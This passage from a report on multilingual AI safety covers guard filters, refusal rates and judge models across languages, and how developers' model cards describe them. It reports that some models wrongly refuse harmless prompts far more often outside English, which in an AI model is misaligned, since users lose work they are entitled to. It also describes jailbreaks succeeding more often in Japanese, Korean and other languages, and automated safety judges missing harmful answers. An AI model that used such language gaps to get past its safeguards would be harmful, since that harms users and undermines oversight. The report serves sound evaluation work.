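$$\text{share getting through} = \text{share the filter misses} \times \text{share the model answers harmfully}$$

Llama Guard's larger version missed 41% of harmful requests in English and 50% in the other languages. If the model it protects answered 5% of harmful requests harmfully in every language (an invented figure), about 2.1% would get past both layers in English and 2.5% in the other languages, so the whole system would be almost as safe there despite the weaker filter. If the model answered 40% harmfully in the other languages (also invented), 20% would get past both. These calculations assume that the model and the filter fail independently. They probably don't, since a request that is hard for one language model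 to recognise is likely to be hard for another, and the true figures would then be worse. A deployer therefore needs results for each layer and for the whole system.

### Harms that translation leaves out

*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* bases its test prompts on harms found in Taiwan, because prompts translated from English miss local harms. MediaTek Research, the research arm of a Taiwanese chip company, wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin. Half are harmful, such as a fake delivery notice, and half are harmless lookalikes, such as a genuine one. MediaTek then compared its own guard model, Breeze Guard, with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3.

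The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) with precision (the share of flags that are correct):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On scams, Granite Guardian scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, the score a filter would get if it caught only a tenth of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Breeze Guard scored 0.85 or 0.93, depending on whether it wrote out its reasoning first. On illegal financial advice, Granite Guardian scored 0.38 and Breeze Guard scored 0.73 or 0.80. One common Taiwanese scam tells people to cancel an instalment plan at a cash machine. The wording is polite and free of threats, so detecting the scam requires knowing that cash machines in Taiwan cannot do this.

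On two English tests, Granite Guardian instead scored higher than Breeze Guard, 0.65 to 0.49 and 0.87 to 0.83 (using Breeze Guard's better mode). So a Taiwanese bank couldn't have relied on an English score to choose a filter.

MediaTek's explanation, that a guard model needs local knowledge from pre-training, is less well supported than the scores. Breeze Guard had both local pre-training and more than 12,000 synthetic training prompts about Taiwanese harms, while Granite Guardian had neither. Training Granite Guardian on the same prompts would show which made the difference. Granite Guardian also scored a perfect 1.00 on political manipulation, another category full of local slang, perhaps because the insults there look hostile even without knowledge of the slang. MediaTek also tested its own product on its own benchmark, with only about 33 harmful prompts per category.

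### When the rules are in another language

Some guards let the deployer replace the vendor's harm categories with a written policy. This helps when the danger is specific to the users. For example, telling a political refugee to contact her home country's embassy may look harmless under a general policy, but it could expose her to arrest. However, the language the policy is written in can change the guard's verdict.

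Mozilla.ai tested three guardrails in English and Farsi for *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and translated them into Farsi. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60 questions. The guardrails then checked every answer against an English policy and again against the same policy in Farsi. One of the researchers, a fluent Farsi speaker, scored the answers by hand.

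Ideally, a guard would judge an answer the same way whatever language the policy was written in. Glider, a guard that scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by two points or more when the policy's language changed in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answer. GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points or more in at most 3.3% of cases.

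FlowJudge is a less safe choice than it looks, because it rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers above its English ones, while the human scorer did the opposite. The human scores averaged 4.10 for English and 3.55 for Farsi. FlowJudge's scores, averaged over the two policies, were 4.53 for English and about 4.74 for Farsi. The researchers suspect that FlowJudge's scores were stable because it was lenient with everything.

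The study was small, with sixty questions and one human scorer. The researchers also ran Glider and FlowJudge only once each, so some of Glider's swings may be ordinary model randomness unrelated to Farsi. They ran GPT-5-nano three times, so its smaller figures are more reliable. Glider's explanations for some verdicts also included names and terms that did not appear in the answer being judged. The researchers saw these inventions more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi, and a deployer who reads only the verdicts would miss them.

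### What vendors list

Microsoft and AWS both publish lists of languages for the filters they sell. Microsoft trained and tested its filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its *Prompt Shields* page lists the same eight for its detector of attempts to override a model's rules. Three other Microsoft filters work only in English.

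AWS's lists are longer. Counting scripts separately, the two companies' lists compare as follows:

| Filter | Microsoft | AWS, Standard tier | AWS, Classic tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm and prompt attacks | 8 trained and tested | 17 tuned and tested, 67 tested only | 3 tuned and tested |
| Topics or categories the deployer defines | English only (standard version) | 17 tuned and tested, 83 tested only | 3 tuned and tested |
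| Whether an answer matches its source documents | English only | English, French, Spanish | English, French, Spanish |

Neither Microsoft nor AWS has tuned its general harm filter for a language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Of the nine Southeast Asian test languages in Shan and Yang's study, Microsoft lists only Chinese, while AWS's harm filter covers all but Lao. Both companies list the fewest languages for the feature that checks answers against source documents. That check would be especially useful for a health chatbot that answers from a clinic's own leaflets, but neither company offers a tested version in Swahili.

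For languages not on the lists, Microsoft's warning that quality might vary probably describes guard models more accurately than AWS's word "ineffective", since Llama Guard got worse in Shan and Yang's other languages but did not stop working. AWS's wording is safer, though, for a deployer with little time.

The language lists are easy to miss. Microsoft advertises support for "more than 100 languages" in *Azure AI Content Safety*, the product's entry in its model catalogue, and a customer who read only that entry could easily assume the filter had been tested in Swahili. AWS added Spanish and French in December 2024. It added the longer lists six months later, but only in the new Standard tier. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives the three-language Classic tier as the default, so a customer who never changes that setting gets the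 shorter list.

### Copilot's election block

Language gaps also occur in features that a company adds to one product. In 2024 Microsoft and Google made their chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, decline questions about elections. Researchers had found factual errors in 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions and shown that chatbots would help plan disinformation campaigns.

Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, in *Chatbots* (2024), a report by the research group AI Forensics, tested how consistently the block worked. They wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the American one. Native speakers checked translations into nine other languages. The team asked Copilot every question twice on 17 and 18 July 2024, always from Dutch internet addresses, so the user's apparent location can't explain the differences between languages.

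They had good evidence that the block was separate from the model. Blocked replies always used the same stock sentence, and the web page's code marked it as a disclaimer instead of an ordinary answer. For questions about the European election, these were the shares blocked:

| Language | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| Spanish | 58% |
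| German | 28% |
| Dutch, Greek, Romanian, Swedish | 20–30% |

Lack of data can hardly explain German's position, since German has far more digital text than Polish. The block rate also varied by topic. Copilot blocked 64% of Romanian questions about the American election, more than double the rate for the European one. Changing only the phrase that named the election changed the overall rate by up to 19 percentage points. These patterns would fit a block that used a list of terms for each language, with some lists more complete than others, but Microsoft had not published how the block worked.

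The figures show that Microsoft applied its policy far more reliably to English speakers than to German speakers. They don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, since most of the questions were innocent and a blocked user loses correct answers along with wrong ones.

Google's block was more consistent across languages. The web version of Gemini declined 98 of a smaller set of 100 questions in five languages. But when the team sent ten English prompts about campaign strategy to Gemini models through the API, which other companies use to build their own products, the election block never appeared. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* found the same difference for German state elections later that year. Gemini's block was extremely effective in the browser, while 45% to 60% of the answers through the API were inaccurate. Like Anthropic's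 helpline banner, the block was part of the company's own product.

Copilot's block on election questions kept changing. In May 2024, two months before the AI Forensics test, Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* found that Copilot answered no election questions in some languages, including English and Portuguese, and refused only occasionally in others. In August, AlgorithmWatch found that Copilot blocked about 35% of German questions. The group told Microsoft, and by the state election in late September the rate was about 80%, although Copilot still almost never blocked questions about some parties and candidates.

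Stanusch and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tried 50 of the European questions again about three months after the first test, in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The share blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. All four languages were now at roughly 30%. The gap between them had nearly closed because most of the blocking in English had stopped.

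This doesn't contradict AlgorithmWatch's result, which concerned a different election and a language that the retest left out. The European vote had been over for months by then, and Microsoft may have relaxed that part of the block deliberately. The researchers noticed the change by chance. All these audits date from 2024, so they don't show what Copilot does today, but they do show how quickly a published rate can go out of date. They also show why a company should publish the actual rate for each language. In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft could truthfully have said that the block worked about equally well in all four languages without saying how often it worked.

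### Which layer failed?

The AI Forensics team could tell which layer was failing because the block left a visible mark on the page. Outside testers usually have only the answers. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had this problem in March 2026, when it compared English and Persian answers about antisemitism and the war in Iran.

ADL's *Lost in Translation* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight prompts, each repeated ten times in English and ten times in Persian. That makes 640 answers, though ADL gives the total as 800. All four chatbots named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian. When asked whether American behaviour towards Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English. In Persian, where the equivalent is a common insult, it mostly discussed national interests. Persian answers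 were also shorter, and several described the war as a future possibility.

Eight prompts on one subject can't support a general claim about Persian safeguards. ADL also translated the Persian answers with another Gemini model and had a native speaker check only 20 of them, so the translation may have softened some of the wording. It is less likely to explain the missing facts. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none.

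ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), presents the results as a disparity in "safety guardrails". The chatbots' answers also fit several other explanations. The models may have learned from Persian text that uses the insult without comment, as ADL itself suggests, which would make pre-training the cause. Refusal training may have carried over poorly to Persian. An output filter may have let through in Persian what it would have stopped in English, or no filter may have been involved in either language.

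Another possibility is that ChatGPT may have searched the web for English questions but not for Persian ones. That would explain why the Persian answers lacked both links to sources and information about the war, and the fault would lie in a search feature rather than a safeguard. ADL says it is "not clear" why the Persian answers so often missed current events.

Each explanation requires a different fix, and a deployer who builds on one of these models through an API would inherit only some of the faults. An outside tester can narrow down the explanations by sending the same Persian prompts through the API with web search on and then off. The tester would need the company's logs to find out whether a filter ran on a particular answer and what result it returned.

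## How a gap between languages is measured

ADL's eight Persian prompts showed that four chatbots answered differently in two languages, but they were too few to measure the size of the difference, which a deployer needs to know when choosing a model. To measure it, a tester sends the same harmful requests in both languages, grades the answers and compares the unsafe response rates. The tester makes choices at every step, and some of them change the result by more than the gap itself.

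### Choosing the harms, the languages and the pass mark

A tester first decides which harms matter to the people who will use the product. For the clinic in Nairobi, these would include self-harm and dangerous medical advice, in Swahili and in the mixture of Swahili and English that its patients write. Local people can point out harms that a developer elsewhere would miss. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise of this kind across the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024 and described it in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

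A language name alone, such as "Cantonese" or "Albanian", is usually too vague to define what to test. Cantonese has no standard written form, and its speakers live under several legal systems. So the Canadian team in a ten-language joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the Hong Kong variety in traditional characters (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*).

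The tester should also set the pass mark before seeing any results, because it is tempting afterwards to set it just below the model's score. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) called a model safe in a language if at least 99% of its outputs were safe, and "highly unsafe" if more than 10% were unsafe. Showing that a model meets a 99% standard takes many prompts, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Translated prompts

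Most testers write prompts in English and translate them. If the translations match the originals, differences in the answers can't come from differences in the requests. The usual method is machine translation followed by a native speaker's corrections, which can take a lot of work. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin. For Telugu, the team translated some prompts from English versions of Japanese originals, so any error in the first translation carried over into the second.

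Small translation errors can change what a test measures. One English prompt in the exercise was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy". That request is more innocent, so a tester would learn little about the safeguard if a model failed to refuse it. A native speaker has to check that a translated prompt means the same thing and that somebody might plausibly write it. Translators in the exercise had to leave personal names, computer code and many technical terms unchanged, which kept the prompts comparable but produced Farsi text with English scattered through it. The Farsi was also formal, whereas people often chat informally.

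The native speaker should also ask whether the request is still harmful where the users live. One prompt was meant to test how models would treat the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything. Some translations also fail. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) flagged and dropped prompts that came back untranslated, which would have tested English twice.

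### Prompts written in the language itself

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms the English author thought of. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, instead assembled 2,951 prompts written natively in Albanian. The prompts cover 11 categories, with at least 200 in each, and imitate the short messages people type into chatbots. Some take the point of view of a vulnerable young person, and others that of someone with bad intentions. A project manager checked that each prompt clearly belonged to one category.

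A tester can use this set to find out how often a model fails in Albanian and on which harms, but measuring a gap between languages with it is harder. If a model failed on 10% of these prompts and on 5% of some English set (both figures invented), the reason might just be that the Albanian prompts are harder. Each prompt comes with an English version, but that version is uncorrected output from Google Translate, so testing with it would bring back the translation problem in the opposite direction. Although the prompts were written natively, they are in Standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the set may underestimate the risk because it leaves out dialect and slang.

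As a compromise, a tester can translate a prompt and swap one detail for a local equivalent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares plain translations with localised versions that use the same template, language and judge. Localising lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven leading models on one set of prompts and six of seven on another, but raised it for two other models, Apertus-8B and a version of Olmo. Translated prompts can therefore overstate or understate the rate, so a tester can't correct for them with a fixed margin.

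Localised prompts test both whether the model knows the culture and whether its safeguards work in the language. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety* (2026), Professor Lam recommends testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language first, then multilingual performance. The Taiwanese cash-machine scam would suit this approach, because if a filter misses the scam even in English, improving its Mandarin won't fix the problem.

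A serious test probably needs parallel prompts to measure the gap and native ones to find the failures that parallel prompts can't reach.

### Running the model

The tester then sends every prompt to the model twice, once without its filters and once with them on. The first run measures refusal training, and the second measures what users would encounter. If a model gave harmful answers to 12% of requests without its filters and 3% with them (invented figures again), a deployer who gets the model without the filters should plan for 12%.

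Each prompt needs the same number of attempts in both languages. The 61-configuration study found that models are less consistent in lower-resource languages, so one attempt per prompt can miss failures there. But a tester who tries each prompt five times in Swahili and once in English will make Swahili look worse than it is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of attacking three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed which of two methods looked more dangerous.

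A test for gaps between languages should include harmless prompts in the same run as harmful ones, because a test with only harmful prompts can miss a gap. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, one model refused harmful prompts about equally often in every language, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the eleven other languages.

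### Grading the answers

Testing hundreds of prompts in each language produces more answers than people can comfortably read. The crudest shortcut is to search each answer for a stock refusal phrase and count any answer without one as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues graded attacks in lower-resource languages this way and got an average success rate of 96.0%. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the rate was 2.7%.

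*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) shows how the shortcut of searching for refusal phrases can fail. A model asked to advertise laundry detergent to children as something to consume warned about the danger instead. The search scored this answer as a successful attack because it contained no recognised refusal phrase. LLM judges can also fail, and in another case one scored an answer as harmful although the model had misunderstood the request and written about something else.

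Garbled and irrelevant answers need their own label. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) labeled answers safe, unsafe or invalid. *The Language Barrier* reported both the harmful rate and the share of answers that addressed the request.

Researchers disagree about whether to translate answers into English before grading them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) translated them and found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* graded the original text because preliminary experiments suggested this was more accurate. Translation lets a tester use a strong English grader, but it can tidy up a garbled answer or soften a harmful one. The second paper also had native speakers label 100 answers per language and measured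 agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.86 in English and 0.70 in Bengali, so grading was less certain in Bengali.

Changing the judge can alter the size of a gap without altering its direction. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that were told to answer either in English or in the language of a page they had retrieved. Harmful answers were more common in the page's language, by 7.1 points according to one judge and 5.4 according to another. According to both judges, they increased in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and decreased in Swahili. Adding a second judge is an easy way to check which findings depend on the first, although both judges can miss the same harms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in 28 languages in which models used as graders struggled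 with subtle, context-dependent harm such as microaggressions.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

The exercise led by Singapore is still unusually informative because people checked the judge's work in every language. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open-weight models. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) identifies them as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but the full report, first issued in June 2025, gives the results anonymously, for "Model A" and "Model B". One model officially supported several of the languages, while the other listed only English.

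The English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking (mostly attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or reveal a secret), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were deliberately harmless. The teams produced over 6,000 translated prompts, although not every language got the full set. Singapore ran the models, and a third model judged the answers. Native or fluent speakers then decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal, and their decisions overrode the third model's.

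On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. No language fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B, and all stayed within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The language chapters show how much variety lies behind those averages:

| Language | Safeguards compared with English | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about as frequent; no jailbreak prompts tested | 5% or less |
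| Farsi | Of 496 answers, 21 unacceptable where the English one was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point apart overall; 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% and 33% of the time, against 26.3% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Malay | Generally weaker | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | 65% and 67% of answers to jailbreaks acceptable | 10.6% |
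| Swahili | Models up to 31 points apart within one harm category | 5% or less |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; many answers harmless only because they were irrelevant | 15.0% |

Cantonese looks better partly because its test left out jailbreaks, the weak point in most languages. English did not always score best. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. Some of the smaller differences mean very little. On one small dataset, the Japanese team's automated grading rated 91.7% of a model's responses acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt.

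Models often replied in the wrong language, which makes their safety scores harder to interpret. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and the Japanese team found English in 62% of one set of outputs. A refusal in English may count as a success, yet it does little for a distressed person who reads only Telugu. Some of the "Telugu" results also partly measure how the model behaves in English.

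### What the judge missed

The judge's most common error was to accept a harmful answer because it included a warning. For example, a model would say that something was illegal and then explain how to do it, and the judge would mark the answer acceptable. The Farsi failures were subtler. Asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, a model advised in English to avoid contact and report him, but in Farsi it suggested talking to him directly, and the judge passed the Farsi answer. The judge also overlooked Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem rude.

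A judge can agree with human annotators on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones, as the Japanese results show. Across the two models, annotators checked 800 answers to one set of prompts and found 111 unacceptable. The judge caught 52 of these and flagged nothing that the annotators had passed. It therefore disagreed with them about acceptability in only 59 cases, or about 7%, even though it missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. For one of the models, its verdicts would have given an unacceptable rate of 10%, where the human figure was 20%.

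(Most of the other disagreements in this set were about whether a safe answer counted as a refusal. The headline figures in the table above may include some disputes of that kind, since the French chapter reports that judge and humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.)

If the institutes had relied on the automated judge alone, they might have reported no notable gap. In their first statement, in February 2025, they said that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages and that human review then found errors, particularly in Telugu and Farsi. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also points out the judge's errors in this exercise, so developers have been warned of the problem.

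Human graders are an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers frequently disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's name while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. If so, the judge was even less accurate than it seems. However, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than differences between annotators.

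The organisers also acknowledge that they graded only one run per language, after checking in three languages that repeated runs gave similar totals, and that they relied on public prompt sets, which can't represent every risk. They warn against reading the results as showing whether either model was safe to release. Both models are now old, so the exercise is most useful as evidence about methods.

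### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends a model the same 200 prompts in English and in language X, and a judge grades the answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Safe in X | Unsafe in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 172 | 20 | 192 |
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The unsafe response rate is 8 out of 200 in English, or 4%, and 24 out of 200 in X, or 12%. The gap is 8 points. Only the prompts that failed in one language but not the other affect it. If $b$ is the number that failed only in X, $c$ the number that failed only in English and $n$ the total, then

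$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{20 - 4}{200} = 8\%$$

A different 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error estimates how much:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{24 - 1.28}}{200} \approx 2.4\%$$

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 3.3 to 12.7 points. It excludes zero, so chance in the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But it is too wide for the tester to say whether X is slightly worse or much worse. Using parallel prompts narrowed the interval a little. Two unrelated sets of 200 prompts with the same rates would have given an interval of about 2.7 to 13.3 points.

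The table also shows how often a prompt that seems safe in English fails in X, which a deployer may care about more. Of the 192 prompts that the model handled safely in English, it failed on 20 in X, or 10.4%. Some of these might also have failed on a second attempt in English, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the English prompts twice would show how many.

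A developer that tests many languages should expect some false alarms. If it tested twenty languages and none had a real gap, an average of one would still fall outside its 95% interval by chance. The developer can identify these by repeating the test with new prompts in any language that stands out.

### Correcting for the judge

So far the example has trusted the judge. Now suppose that fluent speakers check a sample of its decisions and find that it catches 90% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in X. In both languages it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. What the judge reports is then a mixture of unsafe answers that it caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake:

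$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{catch rate} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Rearranging this gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For English the result is $(4 - 2)/(90 - 2)$, or about 2.3%. For X it is $(12 - 2)/(60 - 2)$, or about 17.2%. The gap has grown from 8 points to about 15, which is outside the interval calculated earlier. That interval accounted for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for a judge that works less well in one of the languages.

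The English rate fell because about half of the eight flagged answers were probably false alarms. When real failures are rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate can account for a large share of the flagged answers.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample behind it. If the speakers had found only 30 unsafe answers in X, of which the judge caught 18, the catch rate would still be 60%, but the plausible range would run from about 42% to 75%. The corrected rate for X could be from roughly 14% to 25%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 12%. The speakers' time is often better spent on answers that the judge passed, because those include the failures it missed. They have to choose those answers at random and weight them accordingly, or the estimated catch rate will be wrong.

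### When nothing fails

If a tester sends 100 prompts in a language and gets no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 3%. At that rate, 100 safe answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Testers therefore usually conclude that the result rules out only rates much above 3%. To support the 99% standard in *LLMs Lost in Translation* with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 prompts with no failures. Applying the standard separately to five harm categories would take about 1,500 prompts per language, all checked by native speakers. A judge that misses 40% of harmful answers could also report no failures when there were some.

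### Rankings that change with the denominator

Deployers often want to know which of two models is safer in their language, and the result can depend on which responses the tester counts. Suppose that out of 100 harmful prompts in that language, one model answers 10 harmfully, refuses 80 and garbles 10, while another answers 8 harmfully, refuses 32 and garbles 60. The second model is safer if the tester counts all responses (8% harmful against 10%), but much less safe if the tester counts only those that make sense (20% against 11%). Researchers comparing models across 79 languages reported in October 2026 that rankings change depending on which responses the rate includes.

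Both denominators are valid. The rate over all prompts describes what users would get from the model today, while the rate among intelligible answers leaves out the apparent protection that garbled replies give. If a developer publishes the counts, a deployer can calculate both rates.

### What a developer may say afterwards

The developer in the worked example can say that X is an evaluated language for this model's refusals. It can report that the judge flagged 12% of answers in X and 4% in English on these 200 prompts, with corrected estimates of about 17% and 2%. It can also say that the model is less safe in X for the harms and kind of prompt tested. Whether X counts as a safeguarded language depends on the standard the developer set beforehand. If that standard was a rate below 5%, X fails regardless of the English result.

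The developer can't use the result to support claims about other harms, a dialect that the prompts left out, longer conversations or the next version of the model. If the tester ran the model alone, the result also doesn't support claims about the product with its filters on. The developer can't tell from the size of a gap what caused it.

Claims that two languages perform equally need the most care. If 9 of the 200 prompts fail only in a second language, Y, and 7 fail only in English, the gap is 1 point, with an interval from about −2.9 to 4.9. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", but so could a developer whose test was too small to detect anything. If the judge is accurate, the developer could instead say that Y is unlikely to be more than 5 points worse than English on these prompts, so that a deployer can decide whether 5 points is too many.

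## Supported, evaluated and safeguarded: what developers' documents now claim

A developer can publish a result like the one above in a model card or system card, the document that comes with a model and describes its uses, limits and tests. A deployer who checks one to see whether a model refuses harmful requests in Swahili will often find a large total for languages near the top. This is usually the number of supported languages, and many developers don't say in which languages anyone has tested the refusals.

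### What each claim commits a developer to

A developer might say that its model supports Swahili, that it has evaluated the model's refusals in Swahili, or that those refusals are safeguarded in Swahili. These are different claims, though they sound like degrees of the same one. Each requires the developer to specify more than the one before, and different evidence would disprove each.

| Claim | What the developer has to name | What would prove it false |
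|---|---|---|
| Swahili is supported | The model | The model can't hold a usable conversation in Swahili |
| Swahili is evaluated | The model version, the safeguard and the harms tested | Nobody ran the test |
| Swahili is safeguarded | All of those, plus a standard and a result that meets it | The result falls short of the standard |

A developer can support a language without testing any safeguard in it, as Google did with Gemma 3 (below). It can also test a safeguard in a language and find that the safeguard fails. In the ten-language exercise led by Singapore, most of the Japanese jailbreaks succeeded against one model. That model's refusals have therefore been evaluated in Japanese, but Japanese should not count as a safeguarded language.

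A model can even be evaluated in a language it doesn't officially support. One of the two models in that exercise officially supported only English, but the institutes also tested it in the other languages. The only inference that holds is from safeguarded to evaluated, because a safeguard can't meet a test's standard unless someone runs the test.

Developers also say that a model's training text included a language, which is a weaker claim than any of the others. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim of support, as Google's documents show.

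### The sentence Google dropped

In its model card for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, Google advertises "multilingual support in over 140 languages". The card doesn't list the languages, so a deployer can't check whether Hausa is one of them.

Further down, Google says several teams tested the models for child safety, for harassment, violence and hate speech, and for bias and stereotyping. They ran these tests without safety filters, so the results concern the models' own behaviour. Google reports "minimal policy violations" but adds that the evaluations "included only English language prompts".

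Gemma 3 therefore supported more than 140 languages but was evaluated for safety in only one. The same card reports results from several multilingual tests of ability, so Google was able to test in other languages. On one of these tests, Global-MMLU-Lite, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 75.1 and the 1-billion-parameter version scored 34.2. The tests measured how much the models knew, not whether they refused harmful requests.

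The admission is still one of the most useful sentences a deployer could find in a model card. It's short and exact, and it shows that the clinic in Nairobi will have to test Swahili itself. But it's easy to miss, because it comes at the end of a paragraph of good news. The card's separate list of limitations includes sarcasm and figurative language but not the lack of safety tests outside English.

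The card for the next generation, Gemma 4, no longer has the sentence. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, kept much of the surrounding paragraph, including the phrase "minimal policy violations" and the statement that it tested without filters. The new card doesn't name any language for the safety tests, so readers can't tell whether Google began testing in other languages or just stopped mentioning that it hadn't.

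The claims about support changed too. The Gemma 4 card opens with the same "multilingual support in over 140 languages", but later lists "out-of-the-box support for 35+ languages" and gives 140 as the number of languages in pre-training. By that description, about a hundred of the languages in the opening claim are only training languages. The Gemma 3 card also gave "over 140" as the number of languages in its training data, so the support figure may always have been a count of training languages.

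It's also hard to find out when such a statement changed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the Gemma 4 card 2 April 2026. But the copy on Hugging Face, where many people download the model, cites a technical report from July, so Google must have edited that copy later. A deployer who relies on a safety statement should save a copy of it.

### From Gemma 4 to Gemini

The Gemma 4 card says the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Google's proprietary Gemini models, but doesn't give details. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the claim almost word for word. A deployer therefore has to look up what Google reports for Gemini to learn anything about the languages covered.

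The index dates Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* to February 2026, a few weeks before the Gemma 4 card. Its table of safety results has a "Multilingual Safety" row, which covers an automated evaluation "across multiple languages". If Gemma 4 did go through the same evaluations, Google presumably tested it in more than English, which would be an improvement on Gemma 3.

The result in that row, "+0.11% (non-egregious)", is of very little use to a deployer. The row doesn't name the languages. The figure is a change from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, not a failure rate, so unsafe answers could have gone from 1% to 1.11% or from 20% to 20.11%. It is also unclear whether an increase is good or bad. The note "non-egregious" suggests a small rise in minor violations, but the PDF version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, describes the figures as changes in "performance".

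A pooled change can also hide a bad result in one language. Suppose Google had sent equal numbers of prompts in ten languages. If the unsafe response rate fell by 1 point in nine and rose by 10.1 points in the tenth, the overall change would be +0.11 points. This example is hypothetical and nothing suggests that it happened, but the published figure can't rule it out.

According to the PDF, the evaluations were automated, with no human evaluation or red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful answers out of a model. The ten-language exercise showed how many unacceptable answers an automated judge can miss, so an automated multilingual score especially needs a human check. The figure is for Gemini, and Google published no safety figures for Gemma 4 in any language.

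How much can an average conceal in practice? Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, went back to the 2023 results from XSafety, the ten-language test by Wang and colleagues. These are the shares of safe answers for two of the models:

| Model | Average of ten languages | Weakest language | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.0% |
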